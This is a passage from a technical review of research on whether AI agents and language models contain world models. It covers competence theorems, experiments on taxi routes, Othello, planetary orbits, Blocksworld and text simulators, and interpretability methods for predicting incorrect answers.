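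Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals up to depth 50, the recovered models' average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The models were fairly accurate even though every agent failed completely on some goals, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about accuracy. However, each agent planned with an explicit world model. The experiment therefore shows that the extraction works on agents known to have a world model, but it is little evidence that other agents acquire one through training.

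### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The observer now looks for the value of k at which the agent becomes more likely to press A than B. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that always tossed a coin between A and B would achieve at least half the best success rate without revealing anything. For n tries, the error is at most:

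√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) )

With P = 0.7, 100 tries and δ = 0.2, this gives about 0.081, compared with 0.051 for an agent that does not choose at random.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. In the warehouse example, "at most seven successes in ten tries" covers 968 sequences of successes and failures. The observer can instead offer the robot a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. An optimal robot prefers three successes in a row (34%) to one failure (30%), but prefers one failure to four successes in a row (24%). Those two choices place the probability of success between 0.68 and 0.72. In general, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, again for failure rates below one half.

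The same error bound holds when the agent can't fully see the state, even if every state looks identical to it. Cifuentes calls this somewhat counterintuitive and explains that the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent has to know the probability to make the right first choice. After that choice it can move at random, since it will eventually return to the box and the goal has no deadline. It may even achieve the goal without knowing it.

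This explanation also implies that an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world if its goals referred only to what it observes. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, and leaves open which parts of the world an observer could recover from goals about observations. This seriously limits how far the extension applies, because real tasks usually have deadlines and people often judge success by what they can observe.

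### A limit on competence, but no guarantee

The theorems show that competence across a range of goals implies a good world model, so a forecaster can conclude that an agent without a good model is not competent across the whole range. Suppose the robot's choices on goals up to depth 101 give an estimate of 0.5 for the grip, when the true value is 0.7. By the general bound, (1 − δ) can then be at most 0.42 / (100 × 0.04), or about 0.105. The robot's success rate on at least one of those goals is therefore no more than about a tenth of the best possible. The bound does not identify that goal, and the robot's average performance could still be high.

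This calculation uses a model extracted from behavior. A low probe score does not give the same limit, because the probe may test for the wrong encoding, as the black-and-white probes did in Othello. Richens and colleagues argue that a capable agent's activations must encode the world model, since its choices depend on them. But the extraction combines answers to many separate questions, so no single set of activations has to contain the number 0.7. The extraction is also a test of behavior, so a forecaster learns little from it that other tests of long goals would not show. To learn more than behavior shows, the forecaster needs an internal measurement and evidence that it would have found a good model if there had been one.

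The reverse inference, from a good model to competence, has only partial support. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model contains enough information to work out a low-regret strategy, with regret that grows in proportion to the model's error. But the system still has to work out that strategy. A beginner can know all the rules of chess, which perfectly model how the board changes, and still play badly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might learn a good model but plan badly, in which case their extraction method could miss knowledge that a probe would find. A system might also pursue some other goal, or be unable to turn its knowledge into output, as with Othello-GPT and the color of a disc. In experiments described later, language models follow the rules of a task but fail to reach its goals.

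A good world model therefore removes one obstacle to broad competence, but the system may still lack other things it needs. A poor world model is stronger evidence against broad competence than a good one is for it. If a system's benchmark scores rise while its model of the domain stays poor, the scores probably come from tasks that don't require pursuing many long goals there. The theorems don't establish whether the world model or the competence develops first during training, so they alone give no reason to expect a good world model to be an early warning of broad competence.

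### How well language models fit the assumptions

The assumption of a finite environment with fixed rules is reasonable for a model of Othello or a small simulated world. A language model that works as an agent on a company's software has no finite list of states. Zhu describes a more realistic setting, in which an agent meets many environments, sees each only partially, and has to infer from experience which one it is in. The extraction also depends on returning to the same state repeatedly, which an agent cannot do after an irreversible action such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file.

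Competence is a harder condition to meet, because the theorem needs one failure rate that holds for every goal in the set, and a language model that handles most software tasks may still fail some completely. Richens and colleagues accept that realistic agents may fail this way, so they measured average regret in their experiment. The result is encouraging, but the environment had 20 states and the agents planned with an explicit model. Language models also usually sample their tokens at random, so Cifuentes's stricter condition on the failure rate applies.

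The number of goals is a smaller problem than it seems, because the proof needs only a small family of either-or goals for each transition, and Cifuentes simplified them further. One could even ask a language model in words whether it would bet on at most seven successful grips or on more than seven. But a correct answer would show only that the model has learned the probability, perhaps from text about robots, and not that it could grip a box. The extraction uses only the system's first choices, so it could recover an accurate world model from a system that cannot carry out any of the goals.

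Another objection is that any behavior can be described as if a model lay behind it. Older theorems are open to this objection. People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls, but under that theorem even a controller that always takes the same action counts as having one. Other classic results let us attribute beliefs to any agent whose choices are consistent, however wrong those beliefs may be. Richens and colleagues reply that their procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities, within a stated error, and that it cannot do so for agents that care only about the next step. This answers the triviality objection well, but they also say their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

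For today's language models, the theorems support only a rule of thumb, that broad competence over long tasks in a domain should require a good model of how that domain changes. Nobody can yet put a language model's failure rate into the formula and calculate how accurate its world model must be.

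## Experiments on maps, Othello and planetary orbits

The theorems apply to agents that succeed at every goal in a wide range, which real networks rarely do. Researchers can also train networks from scratch on worlds whose rules they know, score the networks' world models for coherence, and test which networks still perform well when something changes. If networks with more coherent world models reliably do better, a forecaster could use coherence to judge how a system will perform where no test results exist.

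### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues (2024) took the pickup and drop-off points of Manhattan taxi rides from early 2014 and matched each point to the nearest of 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a list of tokens for the origin, the destination, each move in one of eight compass directions, and the end of the ride. The networks never received a street map. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

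The map experiments used three training sets. "Shortest paths" contains the shortest route for each ride. "Noisy shortest paths" contains the best routes under 50 different patterns of random street delays, like those caused by traffic. "Random walks" contains routes that start at a random intersection and take random legal moves for up to 100 steps.

By the usual tests, the networks trained on these sets were almost equally good. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal moves, and they produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But the networks' coherence scores were very different, and so was their performance when Vafa and colleagues forced detours. At each step, the researchers had a fixed probability of replacing the network's chosen move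 with a random legal one that left enough steps to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Training tokens | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.7 billion | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
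| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The fall from 99% to 69% suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to make the network fail. The shortest routes average about 39 moves, so a 1% chance of a detour at each move affects only about a third of rides, and about a third of the routes failed.

Even the random-walk network scored only 0.50 on compression. It scored 1.00 when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next move after two equivalent routes, so its inconsistencies appeared only over longer continuations.

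Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied, to make the inconsistencies visible. Their algorithm kept the true intersections and drew real streets wherever a route was legal. When a route contained an illegal move, it added the false street that made sense of as much of the remaining route as possible. The map reconstructed from 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes had streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. They then introduced random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional slips.

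### Othello and logic puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random legal games had a compression precision of 0.98 and a distinction recall of 1.00, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27. When the researchers replaced 1% of moves with random legal ones, the random-game version produced legal games 99% of the time and the championship version did so 66% of the time. When they replaced 10%, the figures were 97% and 5%.

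The championship copy's score of zero may be partly an artifact of the probability threshold, which can penalize expert play. The threshold cannot explain the detour results, because the network produced illegal moves in those tests.

They also tested eight existing language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on puzzles in which a series of statements describes how three people sit in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. When the statements determined the arrangement, the models answered 77% to 100% of puzzles correctly. Their compression precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 and their distinction recall from 0.18 to 0.57. (The paper's text says that no model's compression exceeded 40%, but its table gives 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 110B.) GPT-4 answered all the fully determined puzzles correctly, but its compression precision was 0.21.

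These low scores are weaker evidence of incoherence than they seem. A model failed on a state if two equivalent sets of clues led it to different answers about any of five further statements. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it will give conflicting answers about a given statement 18% of the time and pass all five only 37% of the time. Occasional mistakes could therefore produce a score near 0.35. The experiment also had no equivalent of a detour, so it does not show whether the more coherent models would have done better on altered puzzles.

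### An accurate map and an unreliable position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk taxi network and came to a different conclusion about its map. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides passing through it and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction for that intersection. They could then identify the taxi's position from the direction that best matched the activations at a given moment, with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

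The network also used this information. The researchers put a taxi one move from its destination, then edited the network's representation of the taxi's position to match another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. For 94% of the intersections tested, the network chose the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials. The network represented the streets as well. Linear probes on the activations during a ride predicted which intersection each legal move would lead to, with 89.2% accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training.

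A network with such an accurate map can still produce illegal moves because the directions that represent its 4,516 intersections overlap. Most of the variation among them fits into 244 dimensions. The signal for the true intersection is normally much stronger than the rest, but Beckmann and colleagues found that it weakens sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. The activations may then match the wrong intersection, and the network may produce a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position. This situation made up 0.1% of the states in training-like rides and 5.4% of the states in the map test, where it accounted for 57.4% of the rides that left the street network. It was more common in the map test because origins and destinations there were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training.

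Errors of this kind are not random, which may be why the reconstructed map looked so much worse than the map with random errors.

The same weakness lowered the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, the network had the correct intersection at the end of both routes. The disagreements came later, in the long continuations that the test samples. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and changed only the distance to the destination, compression fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest.

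A low compression score is therefore weak evidence of a bad map, though it can still be a sign that a network is unreliable over long sequences. Even a map that researchers can read and that the network demonstrably uses does not guarantee that the network will perform well out of distribution. In a harder detour test, which replaced moves 75% of the time with the legal move the network ranked lowest, the network made an illegal move in 25.6% of rides.

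Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of routes with only legal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success in the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.52 to 0.69. The weights and training data stayed the same, so this is good evidence that losing track of position caused some of the incoherence and some of the fragility. But this method requires someone to know the taxi's true position at every step.

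### Planetary orbits

In their 2025 paper on inductive bias, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits learns anything like Isaac Newton's laws. Johannes Kepler could predict the orbits accurately from geometric patterns, but Newton's laws explained them and also applied to other problems.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of planet positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor.

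In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)). When the program was instead given predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law for all five samples.

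One objection is that the orbits contain little of the information the law requires. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so a network cannot learn that mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to learn how force varies with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The program still found a wrong law, with force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

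In a smaller experiment, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also made mostly poor predictions. Each model received 450 positions from a solar system and ten force values, but the prompt did not identify the values as forces. Even a model that had learned Newton's law perfectly would first have had to infer that it applied, so the results are weak evidence about what the models had learned.

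*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to inductive biases that the transformer lacks, such as spatial smoothness (a tendency to treat nearby positions alike) and temporal locality (a tendency to rely on recent positions). Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with separate tokens, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were neighbors. *From Kepler to Newton* reports that adding simple biases of this kind, which contain little knowledge of gravity, was enough to produce correct world models. The original result still shows that accurate prediction does not guarantee the right world model, but it is weak evidence about networks with a different design.

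### Inductive bias and performance on new tasks

Vafa and colleagues also measured the inductive bias of five network designs on Othello and on the walker on a line. For the walker, scores were high with two positions and fell as the number of positions rose to five. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB, which measures whether a model treats histories alike when they reach the same state, and 0.68 on D-IB, which measures whether it treats different states differently. An LSTM, an older design that updates a fixed-size memory after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

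In Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained copy with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training taught the transformer to predict moves almost perfectly, but it left the first score almost unchanged and lowered the second, D-IB. Part of the reason is that the trained networks tended to merge boards with the same legal moves, as the end detector merges the walker's middle positions. For the trained transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. The other four designs showed a gap in the same direction.

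To test whether these scores predict performance on new tasks, Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to answer three questions about a game in progress: whether there are more black or white discs, whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edge. They combined the two inductive bias scores into a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and compared it with accuracy across ten networks, a trained and an untrained version of each design. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 and conclude that networks with better inductive bias transfer better.

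However, the paper gives the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from its published scores gives almost exactly the same sizes, but all three are negative, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse on the new tasks. The untrained RNN has by far the highest ratio, about 23, because its predictions differ for almost every pair of different boards. They also differ for many pairs of histories that reach the same board, and the network was among the least accurate on every task. Without this network, the correlation on the edge task shrinks from −0.96 to about −0.43.

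Training on Othello games improved accuracy on all three tasks for all five designs, but it lowered the ratio for four of them. R-IB alone is positively correlated with accuracy (about 0.53 to 0.77). This is a reason to test R-IB on other networks, but the support is weak because R-IB was picked as the better-performing half of the score after the results were known. As published, the experiment does not show that a better inductive bias score predicts better performance on new tasks.

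### Varied training data as a common cause

In the taxi and Othello experiments, the more coherent network coped much better with detours, but it had also learned from a larger and more varied dataset. The random-walk taxi data contained about 40 times as many tokens as the shortest-path data, and the coherent Othello network learned from more than a hundred times as many games as the one trained on championship games. The difference in data might have caused both the coherence and the robustness.

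In the taxi results, variety in the training data seems to matter more than the amount of data or the size of the network. The network trained on noisy shortest paths had 14 times as much data as the one trained on shortest paths and about 17 times as many weights, yet it was no more coherent by the compression test and no more robust. In the shortest-path data, taxis never take a wrong turn, so the history after a single forced detour is out-of-distribution. In the random-walk data, taxis wander all the time, so the history after a detour is close to in-distribution. Similarly, random legal moves are normal in the synthetic Othello games but strange in championship play. The experiments do not show how the networks would compare on a change equally unfamiliar to both.

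In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by training four networks on the same random-walk data. One used ordinary next-token prediction. Another used MTP and a third used JTP, methods that also predict tokens further ahead. The fourth used the team's own method, NextLat, which trains a network to predict its own next internal state. The team then replaced 75% of moves with random legal ones.

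| Training method | Compression | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 0.65 | 85% |
| MTP | 0.64 | 95% |
| JTP | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 95% |

NextLat was best or equal best on both measures, as one would expect if coherence helps. But compared with next-token prediction, JTP had half the compression and was slightly more robust, while MTP had about the same compression and was much more robust. Four networks are too few to rule out a moderate link between the measures. The next-token network also did better on both measures than its 2024 counterpart, which scored 0.50 and 74%. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data rather than one, because they found that performance was still changing after the first.

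Other comparisons are also mixed. Beckmann and colleagues compared a network with a much larger one, both trained on random walks with next-token prediction. Both had a compression of 0.52, but the smaller one succeeded in 77.5% of their detour tests and the larger one in 63.1%. By contrast, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction improved both compression and robustness to 1% detours on the shortest-path data. Multi-token prediction left compression unchanged on the random walks, so its effect on coherence may depend on the data.

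Whether the confound matters depends on what the forecaster wants to do. If varied data produces both coherence and robustness, a coherence score can still predict robustness, just as a barometer can predict storms without causing them. The score may be useful when nobody can tell how well a huge body of internet text covers a particular situation. In the taxi experiments, though, a forecaster who knew how the researchers had generated the routes could have predicted which network would handle detours without measuring coherence.

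If the relationship arises because varied data improves both properties, it may not hold when a new training method changes only one of them, as the JTP result illustrates. Developers of language models change their methods often, so a forecaster should be cautious about applying a relationship found in older systems to new ones. Raising the coherence score also might not make a system more robust if the score is only a side effect of good data.

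A stronger test would train many networks on the same data, with different methods, sizes and random starting weights, so that their coherence varied widely. Researchers would then test every network on changes that are equally rare in that data, and check whether coherence is a better predictor than ordinary accuracy of which networks fail.

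## Experiments on pretrained language models

The taxi and Othello networks each learned one small world from scratch, but most forecasts concern language models pretrained on large amounts of text. Researchers have tested whether internal measurements predict how these models handle changed inputs, with mixed results. In a planning task, probes could not distinguish models that would solve larger problems from those that would fail. In question-answering tasks, a check on a model's internal steps predicted which answers were wrong, even on changed inputs. The results differ partly because the planning experiment tried to predict whether a whole model would succeed, while the question-answering experiments tried to predict whether individual answers were correct.

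### Legal moves and reached goals in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which an arm moves blocks on a table, one at a time, until they form a target arrangement. The arm can pick up a block only if it is empty and nothing sits on the block. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* fine-tuned Google's language model gemma2-9b-instruct to write a whole plan from a starting state and a goal. All the training problems had three to five blocks.

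The researchers compared three training sets, each with about 22,000 plans. A conventional planning program wrote the first set, which the paper calls optimal plans. For the second, a program made two to five random legal moves and labeled the final state as the goal. These random walks often undid their own moves, for example by picking up a block and putting it back, so the third set used cycle-free walks, which never revisited a state. On new problems with three to five blocks, models trained on each set reached the goal 97% to 100% of the time, so an ordinary test could not distinguish them.

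The researchers then used two methods to measure how well the models had learned the rules. They ran each model on part of a plan followed by each possible next action, and trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether that action was legal. Over 90% of the possible actions were illegal, so a probe that always predicted "illegal" would have been over 90% accurate. They therefore scored the probes by F1, which is 0 for such a probe and 1 for a perfect one. For all three training sets, F1 was close to 1 from the middle layers onward. Probes for the state itself did less well, detecting whether the arm was empty but not reliably which block sat on which.

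The other measure used the models' output probabilities. The researchers counted how often a model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. This time the models differed widely, and they differed again on problems with six to ten blocks:

| Training plans | Ranked all legal actions first, 3–5 blocks | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 8 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks | Legal plans, 6 blocks | Legal plans, 8 blocks | Legal plans, 10 blocks |
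|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% | 55% | 58% |
| Cycle-free walks | 36% | 53% | 6% | 0% | 53% | 14% | 4% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 59% | 14% | 6% | 64% | 23% | 10% |

The model trained on random walks was best at ranking legal actions and also produced the most legal plans on larger problems, but it never reached a goal. A forecaster who used the ranking score to predict how many goals each model would reach on six-block problems would have put the three models in reverse order.

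The training data probably explain this. The next move in a random walk depends little on the goal, so a model trained on such walks learns to spread probability over all the legal moves. This raises its ranking score but teaches it little about choosing among them. A model trained on optimal plans learns to make one good move, so a low score may reflect skill rather than ignorance of the rules, as with the Othello network trained on championship games. Nearly all of the optimal-plan model's legal plans at six blocks also reached the goal.

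On the larger problems, the random-walk model's probabilities stopped separating legal alternatives from illegal ones, even though most of its plans remained legal. This is possible because a plan stays legal as long as the model's top choice at each step is legal, however it ranks the other moves. Part of the model's lead in legal plans could also come from stopping early, since shorter plans have fewer chances to include an illegal move. Building a tower from six blocks on the table takes ten moves, and a model trained on walks of at most five may stop before finishing.

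The probes for legal actions still did well on the larger problems, whatever the training set. They did well even for a model that reached no goals, so their scores could not have predicted which models would reach their goals. The experiments did not test whether the models use the information that the probes read. The probe analysis also covered only plans with no illegal actions, which made up 4% of the cycle-free model's plans at ten blocks. If the activations become unreliable just when a model starts making illegal moves, this analysis would miss it.

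Even on familiar problems, models can apparently learn the rules well before they learn to use them to reach a goal. The researchers also trained models to write out the state after every move. In a simple delivery domain, where airplanes carry packages between cities, the random-walk version of these models produced legal plans 97% of the time but reached the goal only 5% of the time. With additional training plans, the average success rate of the models that wrote out states rose to 97%.

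These results fit the theorems, which allow a model to have a good world model without being competent. The ranking score identified the model that would break the fewest rules on larger problems, which would help in forecasting the behavior of a system that must avoid forbidden operations. Neither measure predicted goal-reaching, and predicting it probably requires a test of planning. The evidence is limited to three training sets, with three training runs each. The optimal-plan model's 59% at six blocks has a standard deviation of 27 points across runs, so its small lead over the cycle-free model means little.

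### Text simulators in unfamiliar rooms

The Blocksworld models had to choose actions as well as follow rules. A simulator only has to predict what an action will do, so it tests more directly whether knowledge of a world's rules carries over to new situations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to simulate several text environments. One was ALFWorld, a household game in which an agent moves through rooms and does tasks such as cooling a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. The simulator receives the agent's action and writes the game's reply.

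After training on 40,000 recorded games, the simulators predicted ALFWorld's next reply exactly in more than 99% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples but no fine-tuning, did so in 77%. To test whether small errors accumulate, the researchers let seven language models play inside the simulator and then replayed their actions in the real game. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the same agent's success rate when it plays the real game. A ratio of 1 means actions chosen in the simulator succeed in the real game as often as actions chosen in the game itself.

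The two simulators' average ratios were 0.96 and 0.98 on ordinary test games, 0.94 and 0.97 in rooms with new layouts, and 0.96 and 0.94 in new types of room. Ratios for individual agents ranged from 0.66 to 1.32. Both extremes came from GPT-4o-mini, which completed only 4% to 7% of these tasks in the real game, so a few lucky or unlucky games could change its ratio a lot.

The simulator's prompt listed every object in the room, including the contents of closed cabinets, so it did not have to discover the new layouts, only apply familiar rules to a description it had not seen before. This is still generalization, but it is easier than exploring an unfamiliar house.

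Simulators did worse with unfamiliar behavior than with unfamiliar rooms. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, a simulator trained only on games played by GPT-4o had a consistency ratio of 0.49 with GPT-4o-mini, whose weaker play led to situations that GPT-4o rarely reached. Training the simulator on the same number of games from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. The two ratios correspond to only about 12 and 20 successful games out of roughly 200, but the improvement matches the taxi results, where networks trained on random walks handled detours better.

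One-step accuracy was a poor guide to consistency over a whole game. The Qwen simulator's next reply exactly matched the real one 79% of the time in WebShop, an online shopping environment, and 71% of the time in TextWorld, a text adventure. Yet its consistency ratio was lower in WebShop (0.67) than in TextWorld (0.92). One reason is that TextWorld can describe the same state in different words, so exact matching counts some correct predictions as errors. In WebShop, the simulator had to invent search results for a store whose catalog it could not see. Starting the simulation from real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to almost 1.

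The same team tested whether learning an environment's rules helps a model learn to pursue goals in it. They trained a model to predict ALFWorld's and SciWorld's replies, then trained it to act in those environments. It succeeded more often than a model that skipped the first stage, as one would expect if a world model is a useful foundation for competence. However, the first stage also gave the model an extra 1,000 games of experience, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of learning the rules.

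### Predicting which answers are wrong

Instead of asking whether a model will succeed at a harder task, Huang and colleagues tried to predict whether each individual answer was correct. They used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks in which they already knew at least part of how the model arrives at its answers:

- PriceTag asks whether a price lies between two bounds.
- IOI (indirect object identification) gives a sentence such as "Anna and Tom were working at the school. Anna decided to give a book to", which the model should complete with the name that appears only once.
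- RAVEL asks which country a city is in.
- MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- UnlearnHP tells the model to act as if it knows nothing about the Harry Potter books, then asks it which book a passage comes from. A correct response does not reveal the book.

For each task, the researchers looked for the causal variable, an internal value that determines the model's answer. They found it by swapping activations between runs on questions the model answered correctly. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name.

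Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still computes this variable on a new input. Suppose the model completes the sentence about Anna and Tom with "Tom", the second name. The researchers copy the variable from that run into a run on another sentence, about Lena and Omar, which the model normally completes with "Lena". If the variable carries the information "second name", the model should now answer "Omar". They repeat this with k different sentences, and the score is the share of swaps that work:

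score = (1/k) · Σᵢ 1[answer after swap i = answer that the variable implies]

A high score means that the usual mechanism produced the model's answer. The method does not need the correct answer to the new question, because the variable's expected value can come from the model's own answer. However, it cannot check facts directly. If the model had a firm but false belief about which country a city is in, all the swaps could work and the score would be high. The method relies on errors being associated with an unstable internal value, as they often are.

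Value probing is an alternative that requires less compute and no swaps. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second", from the part of the activations where they located the variable. For a new input, the score is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. A low score means the activations lie between the known values or far from all of them.

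The researchers compared these methods with two common ones. A confidence score uses the probability the model gave its own output. A correctness probe is a classifier trained on right and wrong answers, usually on the activations at the last token of the prompt. They measured all four methods by AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

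They then changed the inputs for each task in two ways, without changing what the model had to do. The table gives one change per task, with the result on ordinary inputs before the arrow and on changed inputs after it. The confidence column uses the best of the four versions they tried.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence score | Probe on last prompt token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
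|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency | 96% → 91% | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| RAVEL, prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.84 → 0.91 | 0.90 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.69 | 0.92 → 0.94 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
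| UnlearnHP, rephrased question | 97% → 92% | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.94 → 0.65 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.77 |

On ordinary inputs, the last-token probe did better than counterfactual simulation on PriceTag, MMLU and UnlearnHP. On the changed inputs, it did worse in every comparison. A probe can learn features that happen to accompany wrong answers, and those features may disappear when the currency symbol changes. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

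In another RAVEL test, the gap between counterfactual simulation and the best confidence score grew as the inputs became less familiar. The prompt contained two example cities from the same country, followed by a city from somewhere else. With examples from Vietnam, the model answered 89% of questions correctly, and both methods had an AUC-ROC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score's AUC-ROC fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.93.

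The advantage was small on MMLU, where the researchers knew how the model selects among lettered options but not how it works out an answer in international law or abstract algebra. Value probing was also uneven, and on ordinary RAVEL inputs it was barely better than guessing. Counterfactual simulation is the stronger method but needs many runs of the model per question, and the researchers did not try it on a 70-billion-weight model because of the computation required.

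A related proposal, *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026), measures the smallest change to a model's internal computation that would alter its answer. The idea is that an answer is less trustworthy if a slight change is enough to alter it.

### Forecasting answers and forecasting abilities

Huang and colleagues' result is good evidence that causal use can predict behavior on changed inputs, but it is narrower than most forecasts of AI capabilities because the method only judges answers the model has already given. It would be useful for flagging doubtful answers in a deployed system so that a person can check them. With a sample of unlabeled questions from a new setting, a developer might also use it to notice that the model's usual mechanism often fails there. But AUC-ROC measures only how well a method ranks answers, so even with a score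 of 1, the developer would not know how many of the answers are right.

The method also depends on the model already having the ability. It identifies the causal variable from correct answers, and the model was right 65% to 98% of the time on the ordinary version of each task. In Blocksworld, by contrast, the random-walk model never reached a goal with six or more blocks, so it has no successful plans of that size to study. A forecaster can't use a mechanism that doesn't exist yet to predict whether the next model will manage ten blocks, and that model might solve the problem in some other way.

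Huang and colleagues define "out-of-distribution" relative to the inputs on which they studied the mechanism, not the model's training data, which they cannot inspect. Llama's pretraining data may contain the names of Chinese poets many times. The results therefore show that a mechanism found on one kind of prompt can be used to judge answers to another kind. This is weaker than showing the same for situations that are new to the model.

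An intermediate kind of forecast concerns which rule a model will follow on untested inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) attempted this with 270 small transformers, trained from scratch to judge whether strings of parentheses were valid. The training data fitted two rules equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the nesting rule, the parentheses must also close in the right order. The string "())(" satisfies the counting rule but not the nesting rule, and the training data contained no such strings. Every network classified familiar strings with at least 99% accuracy, but the networks differed in how they classified strings that satisfied only the counting rule.

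The researchers then looked for a pattern in the networks' attention, the mechanism by which a transformer gives some tokens more weight than others. In some networks, part of the attention distinguished positions where closing parentheses had so far outnumbered opening ones. Networks with this pattern on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. In 79 networks that learned to turn English statements into questions, the attention pattern similarly predicted whether a network would move the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence.

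The attention pattern that predicted that networks would follow the nesting rule often made them less likely to follow it. Forcing the attention to be uniform made networks with one common version of the pattern follow the rule more often. A less common version helped networks follow it. In the question task, removing the pattern barely changed behavior on unfamiliar sentences. The pattern may be a by-product of learning the rule, which would make it a useful sign that a network has learned the rule even if the network does not need the pattern.

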